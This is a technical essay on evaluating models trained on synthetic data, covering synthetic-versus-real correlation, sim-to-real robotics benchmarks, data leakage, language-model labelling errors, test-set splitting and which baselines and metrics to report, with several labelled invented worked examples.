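Odunlami and colleagues point out that two distributions have no overlap exactly when some classifier can separate them perfectly. A developer can therefore look for signs of overlap by training a classifier to separate them and testing it on new inputs.

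They applied this test to 32,200 generated images. They took 10,400 photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear from ImageNet, had a vision-language model caption each one, and gave the captions to four image generators. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the whole set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 images because it was expensive to run. Because the content was matched, a classifier couldn't succeed just because one set had more tigers. The team used V-JEPA, a vision model whose training data did not include ImageNet, and it told real from generated images almost perfectly.

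This result makes Ben-David's ceiling useless here and suggests that the distributions overlap little. But it doesn't predict that a model trained on the synthetic images will fail. A classifier needs only one reliable difference to tell synthetic images from real ones, and that difference may be irrelevant to recognising a bear. A low classifier score doesn't prove that the distributions overlap either, since a stronger classifier might still find a difference.

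To show how bad the mismatch could be, the team trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. The team needed real images to build this network, though, and says that normal training would almost certainly never produce one like it.

### What a strong correlation leaves open

In a more typical case, Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from scratch on synthetic images alone and tested them on both synthetic and real images. The networks came from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simple multilayer perceptrons, with depth, width and other settings chosen at random. For each image generator, networks with a higher synthetic error also tended to have a higher real error. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, with an $r^2$ of 0.92, so a straight-line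 fit based on synthetic error accounts for 92% of the variation in real error. The team still concludes that synthetic error is an unreliable substitute for real error and that developers need real data to choose a model.

This caution is warranted even with such a high $r^2$, because a developer has usually discarded the weak candidates already and is choosing among a few good ones. The invented figures below show why this matters.

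| Model | Synthetic error | Real error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% |
| B | 30% | 43% |
| C | 20% | 31% |
| D | 10% | 22% |
| E | 4% | 14% |
| F | 3% | 17% |
| G | 2% | 13% |
| H | 1% | 16% |

The $r^2$ between synthetic and real error is 0.99 over all eight models but only 0.02 over the best four, E to H. Synthetic error reliably separates A from H but doesn't help choose among the last four. A developer who picks H because it has the lowest synthetic error gets a real error of 16%, when G would have given 13%.

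The general reason is that $r^2$ depends on how much the candidates differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their synthetic errors, $b$ the slope of the line and $\sigma$ the typical distance of real errors from the line. Then

$$r^2 = \frac{b^2s^2}{b^2s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose $r^2$ is 0.92 and the developer keeps only candidates whose synthetic errors have a fifth of the original standard deviation. If the scatter around the line stays the same, $r^2$ falls to about 0.32. With a tenth of the original standard deviation, it falls to about 0.10.

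A wrong choice among the best few may make little difference. *Synthics* (2026) used artificial datasets to rank hyperparameter settings for real prediction tasks. Many of the top settings performed so similarly on real data that choosing even one ranked about tenth would have lost little accuracy. The loss in accuracy depends on $\sigma$, which can't be determined from $r^2$ alone.

The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) proposes a simpler measure, the share of model pairs that rank in the same order on synthetic data as on real data. According to the paper, including many variants of one method can distort this share, because an error in ranking that method is then counted many times.

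A correlation also doesn't give the size of the gap between synthetic and real scores. If every real error in the table were 20 points higher, $r^2$ would still be 0.99, but model H would have a synthetic error of 1% and a real error of 36%. To predict a real score from a synthetic one, the developer needs the slope and intercept of the fitted line, which normally means testing several models on labelled real data.

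### Straight lines between familiar and shifted data

Researchers had found similar relations, mostly between pairs of real datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on new data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, many of the points fell close to a straight line.

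| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A re-collected test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Renderings of household objects | Renderings with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |

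Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. The line usually lay below the diagonal of equal accuracy, so models kept their order but lost accuracy. None of these comparisons involved training on synthetic data and testing on real data, and the one with renderings used them for both training and testing.

Pretraining can change how a model's score on familiar data relates to its score on shifted data. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend line from networks trained from scratch. A developer choosing between the two therefore can't assume that the model with the higher score on familiar data will also score higher on shifted data.

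#### Finding the line without labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled data. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer, first on familiar inputs and then on shifted ones. When the accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates follow almost the same line. Unlike the validators in the previous section, this method uses a collection of models to predict each model's accuracy.

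1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled familiar data.
2. For every pair of models, measure the agreement on familiar inputs and on unlabelled shifted inputs.
3. Put the agreement rates on the probit scale and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
4. If the line fits well, use it to predict the shifted accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b,$$

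where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. For CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore reach about 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

On eight shifts where the relation held, the average error of a refined version of the method ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two where it didn't hold, the average error was about five points. The agreement rates didn't follow a line in those two cases either, so a developer could have seen that the estimate was doubtful. The close match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks, and Baek and colleagues leave the reason open.

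With synthetic training data, a flaw shared by every candidate would be a serious problem. If all the candidate monitors had learned to judge by length, they would agree on real conversations just as they did on synthetic ones, and the method would predict high accuracy even if each was right only 55% of the time. A good fit is more reassuring if the candidates were trained on data from different generators and with different recipes.

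### Where the relation breaks down

Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in images of tissue from different hospitals, was one of the shifts without a clear line. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where doing well on shifted data required lower accuracy on familiar data. Choosing the model with the best score on familiar data would then always miss the best one for shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data and irrelevant input features can together be enough to cause a reversal.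 Synthetic data can have both. A label is wrong, for instance, when a language model is instructed to write a harmless conversation but writes a harmful one, and the developer keeps the "harmless" label.

An average over the test set can hide a reversal too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that some of the positive correlations come from pooling very different test examples. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high. The researchers searched for groups on which the models failed, so we can't infer from this figure how common such reversals are.

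*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks with a clear line often lack the kind of shift in which a cue that helped in training becomes harmful. Telltale features of generated data, such as the disclaimer in the earlier example, are cues of this kind. Results from re-collected photographs may therefore overstate how well a score on synthetic data predicts the score on real data.

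### Simulated and real robots

Robotics researchers have a practical reason to study whether simulator scores predict real ones, because tests on a robot take far longer. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a wheeled robot and in a 3D scan of the same room. The real trials took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

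When the simulator used the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation $r$ between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while the real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, gave a correlation of 0.60, but the simulated scores put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. One cause of the mismatch was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped. The models had learned to use the sliding to cut corners.

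The team then turned sliding on or off in the simulator and varied the amount of noise in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and for the route score to 0.875, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five.

The team picked the setting with the highest correlation on the same nine models and the same room, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. They are also uncertain because there are only nine models. The usual 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. Even a good overall correlation may be little help in ranking close competitors. The model with the highest route score in the improved simulator was also the best on the robot, but for the next four models in the simulator's ranking, the correlation with the real scores is about −0.05.

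Scores in simulation can predict real scores better when the simulator closely matches the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between scores on an existing simulated benchmark and scores on four real robot tasks. The correlation was 0.895 when the researchers built simulations that matched the real conditions more closely.

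#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent simulators often rank robot control policies well but differ in how far their scores are from the real ones.

| Study | Ranking | Simulated success or score compared with real |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | All eight policies in the right order | Lower |
| *DREAM* | Comparison between policies preserved | 7 to 14 points lower, with one exception |
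| *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* | Strong correlation on four tasks | Slightly higher |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | One false tie | 2.41 points away on average |

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict what a robot would do in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same policies on a robot and in a reconstruction of its surroundings. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also used learned simulators. A developer who knew only that simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated couldn't tell whether a simulated rate of 70% meant 60% or 80% on the robot. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias, which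 is the simulated success rate minus the real one, averaged across comparisons.

Many of these studies also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, researchers find every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real-world score among those pairs. They then average these largest differences over all the policies. In the invented table above, the result is 1.5 percentage points for all eight models and 3 points for the best four. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) prefers this metric to a rank correlation alone, which counts a swap between nearly equal policies the same as a swap between very different ones.

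A rank correlation is unstable when it covers only a few methods. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four per task, so it pooled 16 combinations of method and task. Pooling can raise the correlation because some tasks are easier than others both in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator can't rank the methods within a task. The benchmark also reports the rank violation separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

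### Choosing models with synthetic validation data

A few studies have tested whether synthetic data can be used to choose a model. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) generated a private substitute for CIFAR-10 and found that models trained on it ranked similarly on synthetic and real test images. But it recommends using synthetic data only as a general guide. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023), researchers made artificial anomalies from a small number of normal images and used them to choose a detector. In seven of eight cases, they picked the one that was truly best.

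Synthetic validation data can be better than real data for choosing checkpoints. *Synthetic Data as Validation* (2023) added artificial tumours to varied CT scans of healthy people and used the resulting scans to choose checkpoints of a tumour detector. These checkpoints tended to do better on unfamiliar data than those chosen using real tumours from the training source. The real validation set was small and came from one source, while the synthetic one was more varied. This gives some support to the first view, but only where the synthetic validation data include variation that the available real data lack.

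One way to add variety is to test the model on data from generators that weren't used to train it. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) proposes doing this by fitting several generators to the real data, then training the model on the output of one and testing it on the output of the others.

A developer with a small amount of real data can train on all of it by using synthetic data for validation. *Synthetic Data for Model Selection* (2021) finds that, in image classification, generated images can replace the held-out validation set when data are scarce. The images were significantly more useful when the researchers calibrated the synthetic error to match the real domain.

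## What makes a real test set independent and suited to the claim

All three views rely on a real test set for the final score. That score is misleading if test examples reached the training data through the generator, if the same language model labelled both the training and test sets, if their labels follow different rules, or if the test examples are unlike the inputs the model will receive in use.

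### Leakage through the generator

Splitting the real data only after running the generator causes what *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls synthesis leakage. Suppose a hospital has 50 scans of a rare tumour and makes 500 more by blending random pairs. If it then sets aside 10 of the original scans for testing, more than a third of the synthetic scans contain part of a test scan.

To rule this out, the developer can record which real examples were used at each stage. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) fitted their generator on 8,012 photographs, used another 2,003 to compare ways of choosing synthetic images, and kept the official test set for the final evaluation.

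Nobody can keep such a record for a generator that another company trained on images from the internet. *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that a classifier with only a few real photographs of a class may be benefiting from thousands more that the generator was trained on. One remedy it tries is editing the generator's weights to remove what it learned about the class. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, instead train each generator only on the classifier's training set.

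Whether the generator's earlier training on real photographs is a problem depends on the claim. A developer who only wants a working classifier can use a generator trained on other people's photographs, as long as the test photographs weren't among them. The surest protection is to test on photographs taken after the generator's training ended.

Otherwise, the developer can search the synthetic data for copies of test images. Copying is common enough to justify this. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite one study that detected memorisation in about 37% of patients' scans. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) separates duplicates, which differ only in things like noise or position, from similar images, which have small anatomical differences. It generates far more images than the training set contains and reports the share of training images with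 at least one duplicate. A developer can calculate the same share for test images.

Some close matches occur by chance, so the count needs to be compared with the count for images that the generator can't have seen. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) examined 61 images that the generator Stable Diffusion had memorised. By one measure of closeness, 31 of them had a near-duplicate among the generated images, but so did 11 images from a control set. Suppose 40 of 1,000 test images have a close match in the synthetic data. If 38 of 1,000 unseen images also have one, images from this source look alike. If only 5 do, the generator has probably copied some of the test images.

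Choosing synthetic images for their realism can increase copying from the training photographs. Kumarasinghe and colleagues compared 16 generator settings and found that the one that scored best on a standard realism measure also produced the images closest to those photographs.

Synthetic validation data can leak too. If a developer trains on one generator's output and validates on another's, both generators may have been fitted on the same real records. *Synthetic data, real errors* suggests fitting the generators on separate parts of the real data, but this leaves each one with less data to learn from. Its experiments fitted every generator on all the real data and found no sign of inflated scores.

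### Test items in other words

A language model can reproduce a test item in different words. Developers often check for overlap by looking for runs of 13 words that occur in both the training data and the test set. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) removed 579 generated textbooks this way, about 0.07% of its corpus, and warns that paraphrases could still get through. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that paraphrasing or translating test items is enough to get them past such filters. They also found that training data written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlapped with test items.

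Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried several standard filters on training items that posed the same programming problem as a test item in different words. The best filter removed 6.5% of them. The team found such items by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and having a language model judge the closest pairs.

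Deleting test items that have reworded copies in the training data may not correct the score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other. In an experiment with a realistic share of reworded items, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on problems without a reworded copy still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, though the model was near chance on it. A developer who suspects this kind of leakage should therefore search for duplicates and also test on a dataset from another source.

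Checkervarty searched the synthetic conversations for exact and near-duplicates of the development and test conversations and found none.

### Prompts that describe the test set

A developer might read the test conversations, notice that many are about medication, and ask the generator for conversations on that topic. The test set would then have influenced the training data even though no text was copied.

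The same prompt is legitimate if it relies only on what a deployer would know. For example, a company that runs a medical chat service knows that its users ask about medication and can use product documents or development conversations to describe them to the generator. Checkervarty covers both situations with one prompt that gives only the concept and another that also describes the kinds of conversation in the evaluation.

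If the synthetic training data was written from a description of the service being tested, the claim has to mention that description. For example, a developer could say that a monitor trained on synthetic conversations written from a description of a service was right 88% of the time on that service. That result doesn't support the same figure for traffic that nobody described. A simple check of the test set's independence is whether someone who had never seen it could have written the prompt used to generate the training data.

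### When a language model supplies the labels

GPT-4o supplied both sets of labels for the high-stakes probes, which can inflate a score. Suppose a probe agrees with a language model's labels on 90% of test conversations, and the language model agrees with human annotators on 87%. The probe's agreement with the humans could be anywhere from 77%, if it repeats all of the language model's mistakes, to 97%, if it differs from the language model only where the language model is wrong.

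The developer can check whether the probe has learned the language model's labeling mistakes by having people label a random part of the test set without seeing the existing labels. In a sample of 200 conversations, the human labels and the language model's would differ on about 26. If the probe matches the language model on 22 of those, it has probably learned the mistakes along with the concept. Its accuracy on the sample is then 9 points lower when measured against the human labels than against the language model's. The developer can subtract those 9 points from the score on the full test set, though the correction is typically off by about 2.5 points.

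The human check of GPT-4o's labels in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is fairly reassuring. Overall, the raters disagreed with GPT-4o's label 13.3% of the time. If each rater had done so independently at that rate, two raters would agree with each other on $0.867^2 + 0.133^2 \approx 77\%$ of labels, which is close to the agreement the study found. If the raters had shared an idea of what counts as high-stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they would have agreed with each other more often. But the sample was small, the raters were the researchers themselves, and GPT-4o had already removed the cases it found ambiguous.

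#### Studies of labels made by language models

Other researchers have found errors that language models share. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four language models with five prompts to make 20 annotators, which labelled 2,459 replies to YouTube videos. When judging whether a reply was rational, most annotators matched the human coders about 85% of the time. Because many annotators made the same mistakes, at least 13 of the 20 matched the human label on only about 80% of replies. If their mistakes had been independent, at least 13 would have matched it on nearly every reply.

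A second language model is a weak check on the first. For two of the three concepts in the study of how much data probes need, Checkervarty kept only examples where two language models agreed with the intended label. Checkervarty also verified 30–40% of them by hand, which is better evidence than the models' agreement.

Good average accuracy doesn't rule out a bias that matters. The human labels in the YouTube study showed no clear link between satirical videos and rational replies, but all 20 sets of model labels showed a positive one. For this concept, the model annotators that agreed better with the human coders on a standard measure tended to distort the result more.

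In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) compared labels from three small open models with human labels on tweets. One model, Zephyr, missed 73% of offensive tweets but wrongly flagged only 3% of the others. Another, Mistral, wrongly flagged 60% of tweets that weren't hate speech. Zephyr missed 32% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the rest, but its estimate of the share of hateful tweets was exactly right, at 43.0%, because the two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out. Larger models may make fewer mistakes, but a developer should still check both error rates against human labels.

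It also makes sense to use a labeller from a different model family than the generator. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on one language model's answers, then had language models judge the students' answers. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as both generators and judges, the excess was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same companies. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was about zero even when each judged its own student. The judges compared whole answers, so these figures don't carry over directly to labels such as "high-stakes".

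If the developer uses human labels to improve the labelling prompt, the final check needs different ones. *BiasTrace* (2026) compared models and prompts for its automatic annotator on 21 human-labelled examples and reserved 86 others for the final evaluation. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.84 down to 0.30 across concepts, so good agreement on one concept does not guarantee good agreement on another.

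### When synthetic and human labels follow different rules

Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Fake it till you make it*, rendered 100,000 faces and trained a network to locate 68 points on them, such as the corners of the eyes. The renderer placed the jawline points on the 3D surface of the head, while human annotators had placed them along the visible outline of the face. These positions differ when the head is turned, so even a network that had learned the renderer's rule perfectly would be marked wrong against the human labels.

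To correct for this, the team trained a second, very small network to convert the first network's predictions into the positions human annotators would mark. It learned from pairs of predicted and human-labelled points, without images. The table gives the average error on two sets of real photographs, as a percentage of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes.

| Training images | Label correction | Common photographs | Challenging photographs |
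|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | No | 5.61 | 8.43 |
| Synthetic | Yes | 3.09 | 4.86 |
| Real | No | 3.44 | 5.71 |
| Real | Yes | 3.37 | 5.77 |

The correction decides which training data look better. Without it, synthetic images do much worse than real ones, and with it they do better.

Wood and colleagues say they achieved the result without a single real image in training. The networks received no real images as input, but the correction still counts as training on real data because it was fitted to human labels on real photographs, and it can't be fitted without them. The second network could also have learned to fix genuine mistakes, for example by moving points into a more typical face shape. But it barely helped the network trained on real images, which suggests that most of the gain came from correcting for the difference in labelling rules.

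An accurate description of the 3.09 would be "synthetic images, with a label correction fitted on real annotations", and the uncorrected 5.61 belongs next to it. A developer without real labels would get an error of 5.61 in an application that expects points on the visible outline. If the application works equally well with either jawline, 5.61 overstates the error.

A developer can check whether the test set and the generator follow different labeling rules by asking annotators to relabel a sample of test examples under the generator's rules. For a monitor, that means giving them the definition of "risky" from the generator's prompt. If the monitor scores much higher with the new labels, much of the apparent error came from the difference in definitions.

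#### Wrong labels in the test set

Some test labels are wrong under any labelling rule. Wood and colleagues also tested on Helen, a collection of face photographs with known labelling errors. The version they used has corrected training labels but keeps the original labels for its 100 test images, so that new results remain comparable with old ones. A correct prediction can therefore be scored as an error.

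If a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ will score

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

on average. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Random errors lower the scores and shrink the differences between models, but don't change their order on average. Errors that the training labels share can change the order, because they reward a model for repeating them.

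Measured disagreement can be much higher than 5%. In the check by McKenzie and colleagues, human raters disagreed with the test label on about 7% of doctors' reports and 25% of the Aya prompts. Some of this disagreement is a difference of opinion, but it makes a lead of a few points on the Aya prompts hard to interpret.

To estimate the label error rate, people can relabel a random sample of the test set. If they recheck only the examples where the model disagrees with the label, each correction raises the model's score, and they miss the wrong labels that the model agrees with.

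### When the test set is unlike deployment

In real use, a monitor also has to score ambiguous conversations like those the probe study left out. If 30% of conversations are ambiguous, and a monitor is right on 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the ambiguous ones, its overall accuracy is 86%, but a test set of only clear cases would give 95%. It is better to keep the ambiguous cases, have several people label them, and report the results on them separately.

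Equal numbers of risky and harmless examples are a problem for measures that depend on how common risky conversations are. A generated dataset such as ToolACE shouldn't count towards a score that the developer describes as real. The developer can trace where each dataset came from and recalculate the average without any that a model wrote.

Some differences between datasets can be measured without labels. The synthetic messages in the probe study averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the test datasets ranged from 23 for the Aya prompts to 804 for ToolACE. A company can compare the length, language and number of turns of its test conversations with those of its current traffic.

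Other differences depend on where the conversation takes place. A request for a stock price is routine for most chatbots, but McKenzie and colleagues consider it high-stakes when the chatbot supplies live trading information to a financial company. They found that cases like this made their probes miss many high-stakes conversations in ToolACE. Before reusing labels from another service, a developer should ask annotators whether those labels would also be correct for the new one.

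A test set from one service in one month supports a claim about that service at around that time. Adding conversations from the same service and month makes the estimate more precise but provides no information about other services or later months. To test how the model performs on other services, the developer has to hold out a whole source, and to test later months, the most recent period.

### Dividing 1,200 real conversations

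Suppose a developer has trained ten monitors on synthetic conversations and has 1,200 real conversations from four chat services. Half of the real conversations are risky. People who don't work on the monitors have labelled all 1,200 and kept the ambiguous cases.

| Source | Development | Test | Unopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 120 | 280 | 0 |
| Medical advice | 90 | 210 | 0 |
| Coding help | 90 | 210 | 0 |
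| Financial advice | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 200 |

1. Lock away the financial conversations before writing any prompts for the generator. If one of their users also appears in another source, drop that user's other conversations. (The table gives the numbers after this step.)
2. In each of the other three sources, put the users in random order. Assign whole users to the development part until it holds about 30% of the conversations, and put the rest in the test part.
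3. Run an automatic search for synthetic conversations that copy or paraphrase any of the 1,200, and remove them before training.
4. Choose one monitor and its threshold on the development part.
5. Score that monitor once on the test part and once on the unopened source.

The developer splits by user because people repeat themselves. Someone who comes back three times about the same debt will use much the same words each time. If those conversations were on both sides of the split, the developer could choose a monitor that suits this person, and that same fit would then raise the monitor's test score.

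Keeping each user's conversations together doesn't make the test conversations independent of each other. If each user has two conversations and the monitor's results on the two have a correlation of 0.5, then 700 conversations provide about as much information as 467 independent ones. This widens the 95% interval around an accuracy of 88% from about ±2.4 points to about ±2.9. For the unopened source, the interval around 81% is about ±6.7 points.

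The results below are invented.

| Data | Accuracy | What the score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic conversations | 97% | The monitor works on more text from the same generators. |
| Development part | 90% | This monitor is a reasonable choice among the ten, but the figure is probably too high because it is the best of ten scores. |
| Test part | 88% | The monitor is right about 88% of the time on new users of these three services, for the same mix of sources and the same share of risky conversations. |
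| Test part, by source | 92%, 87%, 84% | The monitor seems to do better on customer service than on coding help. |
| Unopened source | 81% | The monitor also works on one service that played no part in its development, probably less well. |

The 81% comes from only one unfamiliar service. Accuracy on a fifth service might be 90% or 65%, and the 200 financial conversations can't show which is more likely, however precisely they measure accuracy on the service they came from.

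The same conversations can be used under the other two views. A developer who makes every choice on synthetic data doesn't need a development set and can test on all 1,000 conversations. A developer who prefers to make choices on real data from a different source could use all 300 coding conversations for development and test on customer service and medical advice.

If the developer changes the monitor because of the 81% result, the financial conversations become development data. Any later claim about unfamiliar services then needs test data from a fifth source.

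## Which metrics and comparisons to report

Suppose a monitor trained on synthetic conversations classifies 80% of real ones correctly. That could be a good result if the real conversations are so ambiguous that no monitor does much better. It could also be worthless, because if 80% of the conversations are harmless, a monitor that never flags anything is right just as often. Four more scores help readers tell which is the case.

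- *The same model on held-out synthetic data.* A score of 82% there would mean that the monitor never learned even the synthetic task well. A score of 99% would mean that it learned the synthetic task and then lost 19 points on real data.
- *A trivial baseline on the same real data*, such as always giving the most common answer or judging by length alone.
- *A real-trained reference*, which shows how hard the real test set is.
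- *A model trained on synthetic and real data together*, which shows whether the synthetic data add anything for a developer who also has real labels.

The most important comparison is with the same model trained on real data, because a drop in score from synthetic to real test data has two possible explanations. The model may have learned cues that don't hold for real data, or the real examples may be harder. In VisDA, AlexNet trained on renderings scored 99.9% on new renderings and 28% on COCO photographs. We know the photographs weren't too hard for it only because the same network reached 87% after training on real images.

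A developer with no spare real training data can still get a reference score by cross-validating on the test set, which means splitting it into five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every part has been scored. Checkervarty did this for probes and reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 for each of three concepts. A much lower score from a probe trained on synthetic data therefore couldn't mean that the task was impossible.

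Trivial baselines can be surprisingly strong. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a public collection of children's chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 62.5% of the test images, so always answering "pneumonia" gives an accuracy of 62.5%. They also trained a classifier that used only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.496, about chance, on the official test images.

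A useful comparison for synthetic data is to train such a baseline on the synthetic examples and score it on both synthetic and real ones. If it does well on synthetic data and no better than chance on real data, the generator has introduced a shortcut that doesn't work on the real test set. If it does well on both, the real test set contains the shortcut too, and a good score there is weaker evidence that the main model learned the task.

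### A detector trained on artificial microbleeds

Cerebral microbleeds are small deposits left by blood leaking from vessels in the brain. They appear as dark spots on certain MRI scans, and labelling them takes an expert a long time. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation*, Hsu, Lai and colleagues (2026) drew artificial microbleeds into 75 real scans of people who had none, five to a scan. Each was a dark ellipsoid with soft edges. The team based the ranges for size, shape and contrast on real microbleeds in its training scans.

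They trained a small segmentation network, a 3D U-Net, on these 75 scans, and trained the same kind of network on 78 scans with real microbleeds. Both then marked microbleeds in 52 other scans, half of which contained some. To compare the marks with a neurologist's, the team used the Dice coefficient,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) marked by the network and $B$ the set marked by the neurologist. If the network marks 40 voxels, the neurologist marks 50, and 30 are in both sets, Dice is 60/90, or 0.67. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. Plain accuracy would be useless here, because a network that marked nothing would be right about almost every voxel in the brain. The team averaged Dice over the 26 scans with microbleeds.

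| Measure | Trained on synthetic | Trained on real | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.576 (0.508–0.641) | 0.688 (0.621–0.749) | 83.7% |
| Share of microbleeds found | 0.749 (0.656–0.830) | 0.854 (0.797–0.910) | 87.7% |
| False positives per scan | 1.423 (1.077–1.789) | 1.134 (0.769–1.538) | see below |
| Share of healthy scans with no false positive | 0.308 (0.154–0.500) | 0.577 (0.385–0.769) | 53.3% |

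Brackets show 95% intervals. The abstract reports the share of microbleeds found, about 87% of the reference, which is the row most favorable to the synthetic-trained network. A clinic that wanted to screen patients would care more about the last row, where the real-trained network correctly left 15 of the 26 healthy scans unmarked and the synthetic-trained network only 8.

The choice of reference also changes the picture. When the team trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that configures itself, on the real scans, its Dice was 0.777. Measured against that, the synthetic-trained U-Net retained 74%. Comparing two networks of the same kind isolates the effect of the training data, while comparing with the best real-trained network shows what a hospital would give up. (Even the first comparison isn't quite even, because the real training scans contained 687 microbleeds and the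 synthetic ones 375.)

nnU-Net also illustrates the danger of reporting a single measure. Trained on the synthetic scans, it made only 0.192 false positives per scan, down from 0.500 with real training. On that measure alone, the synthetic data look better than the real data. But its Dice had fallen to 0.240, and it found 27% of the microbleeds instead of 86%, because it marked very little.

A model trained on a small real dataset is often the most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to collect labels. With only 20 real scans, the U-Net reached a Dice of 0.660 and found 81% of the microbleeds, beating every version trained only on synthetic data. Using real scans only to choose the checkpoint raised the synthetic-trained network's Dice from 0.576 to 0.585. As with the high-stakes probes, real labels helped far more when used for training than for choosing a model.

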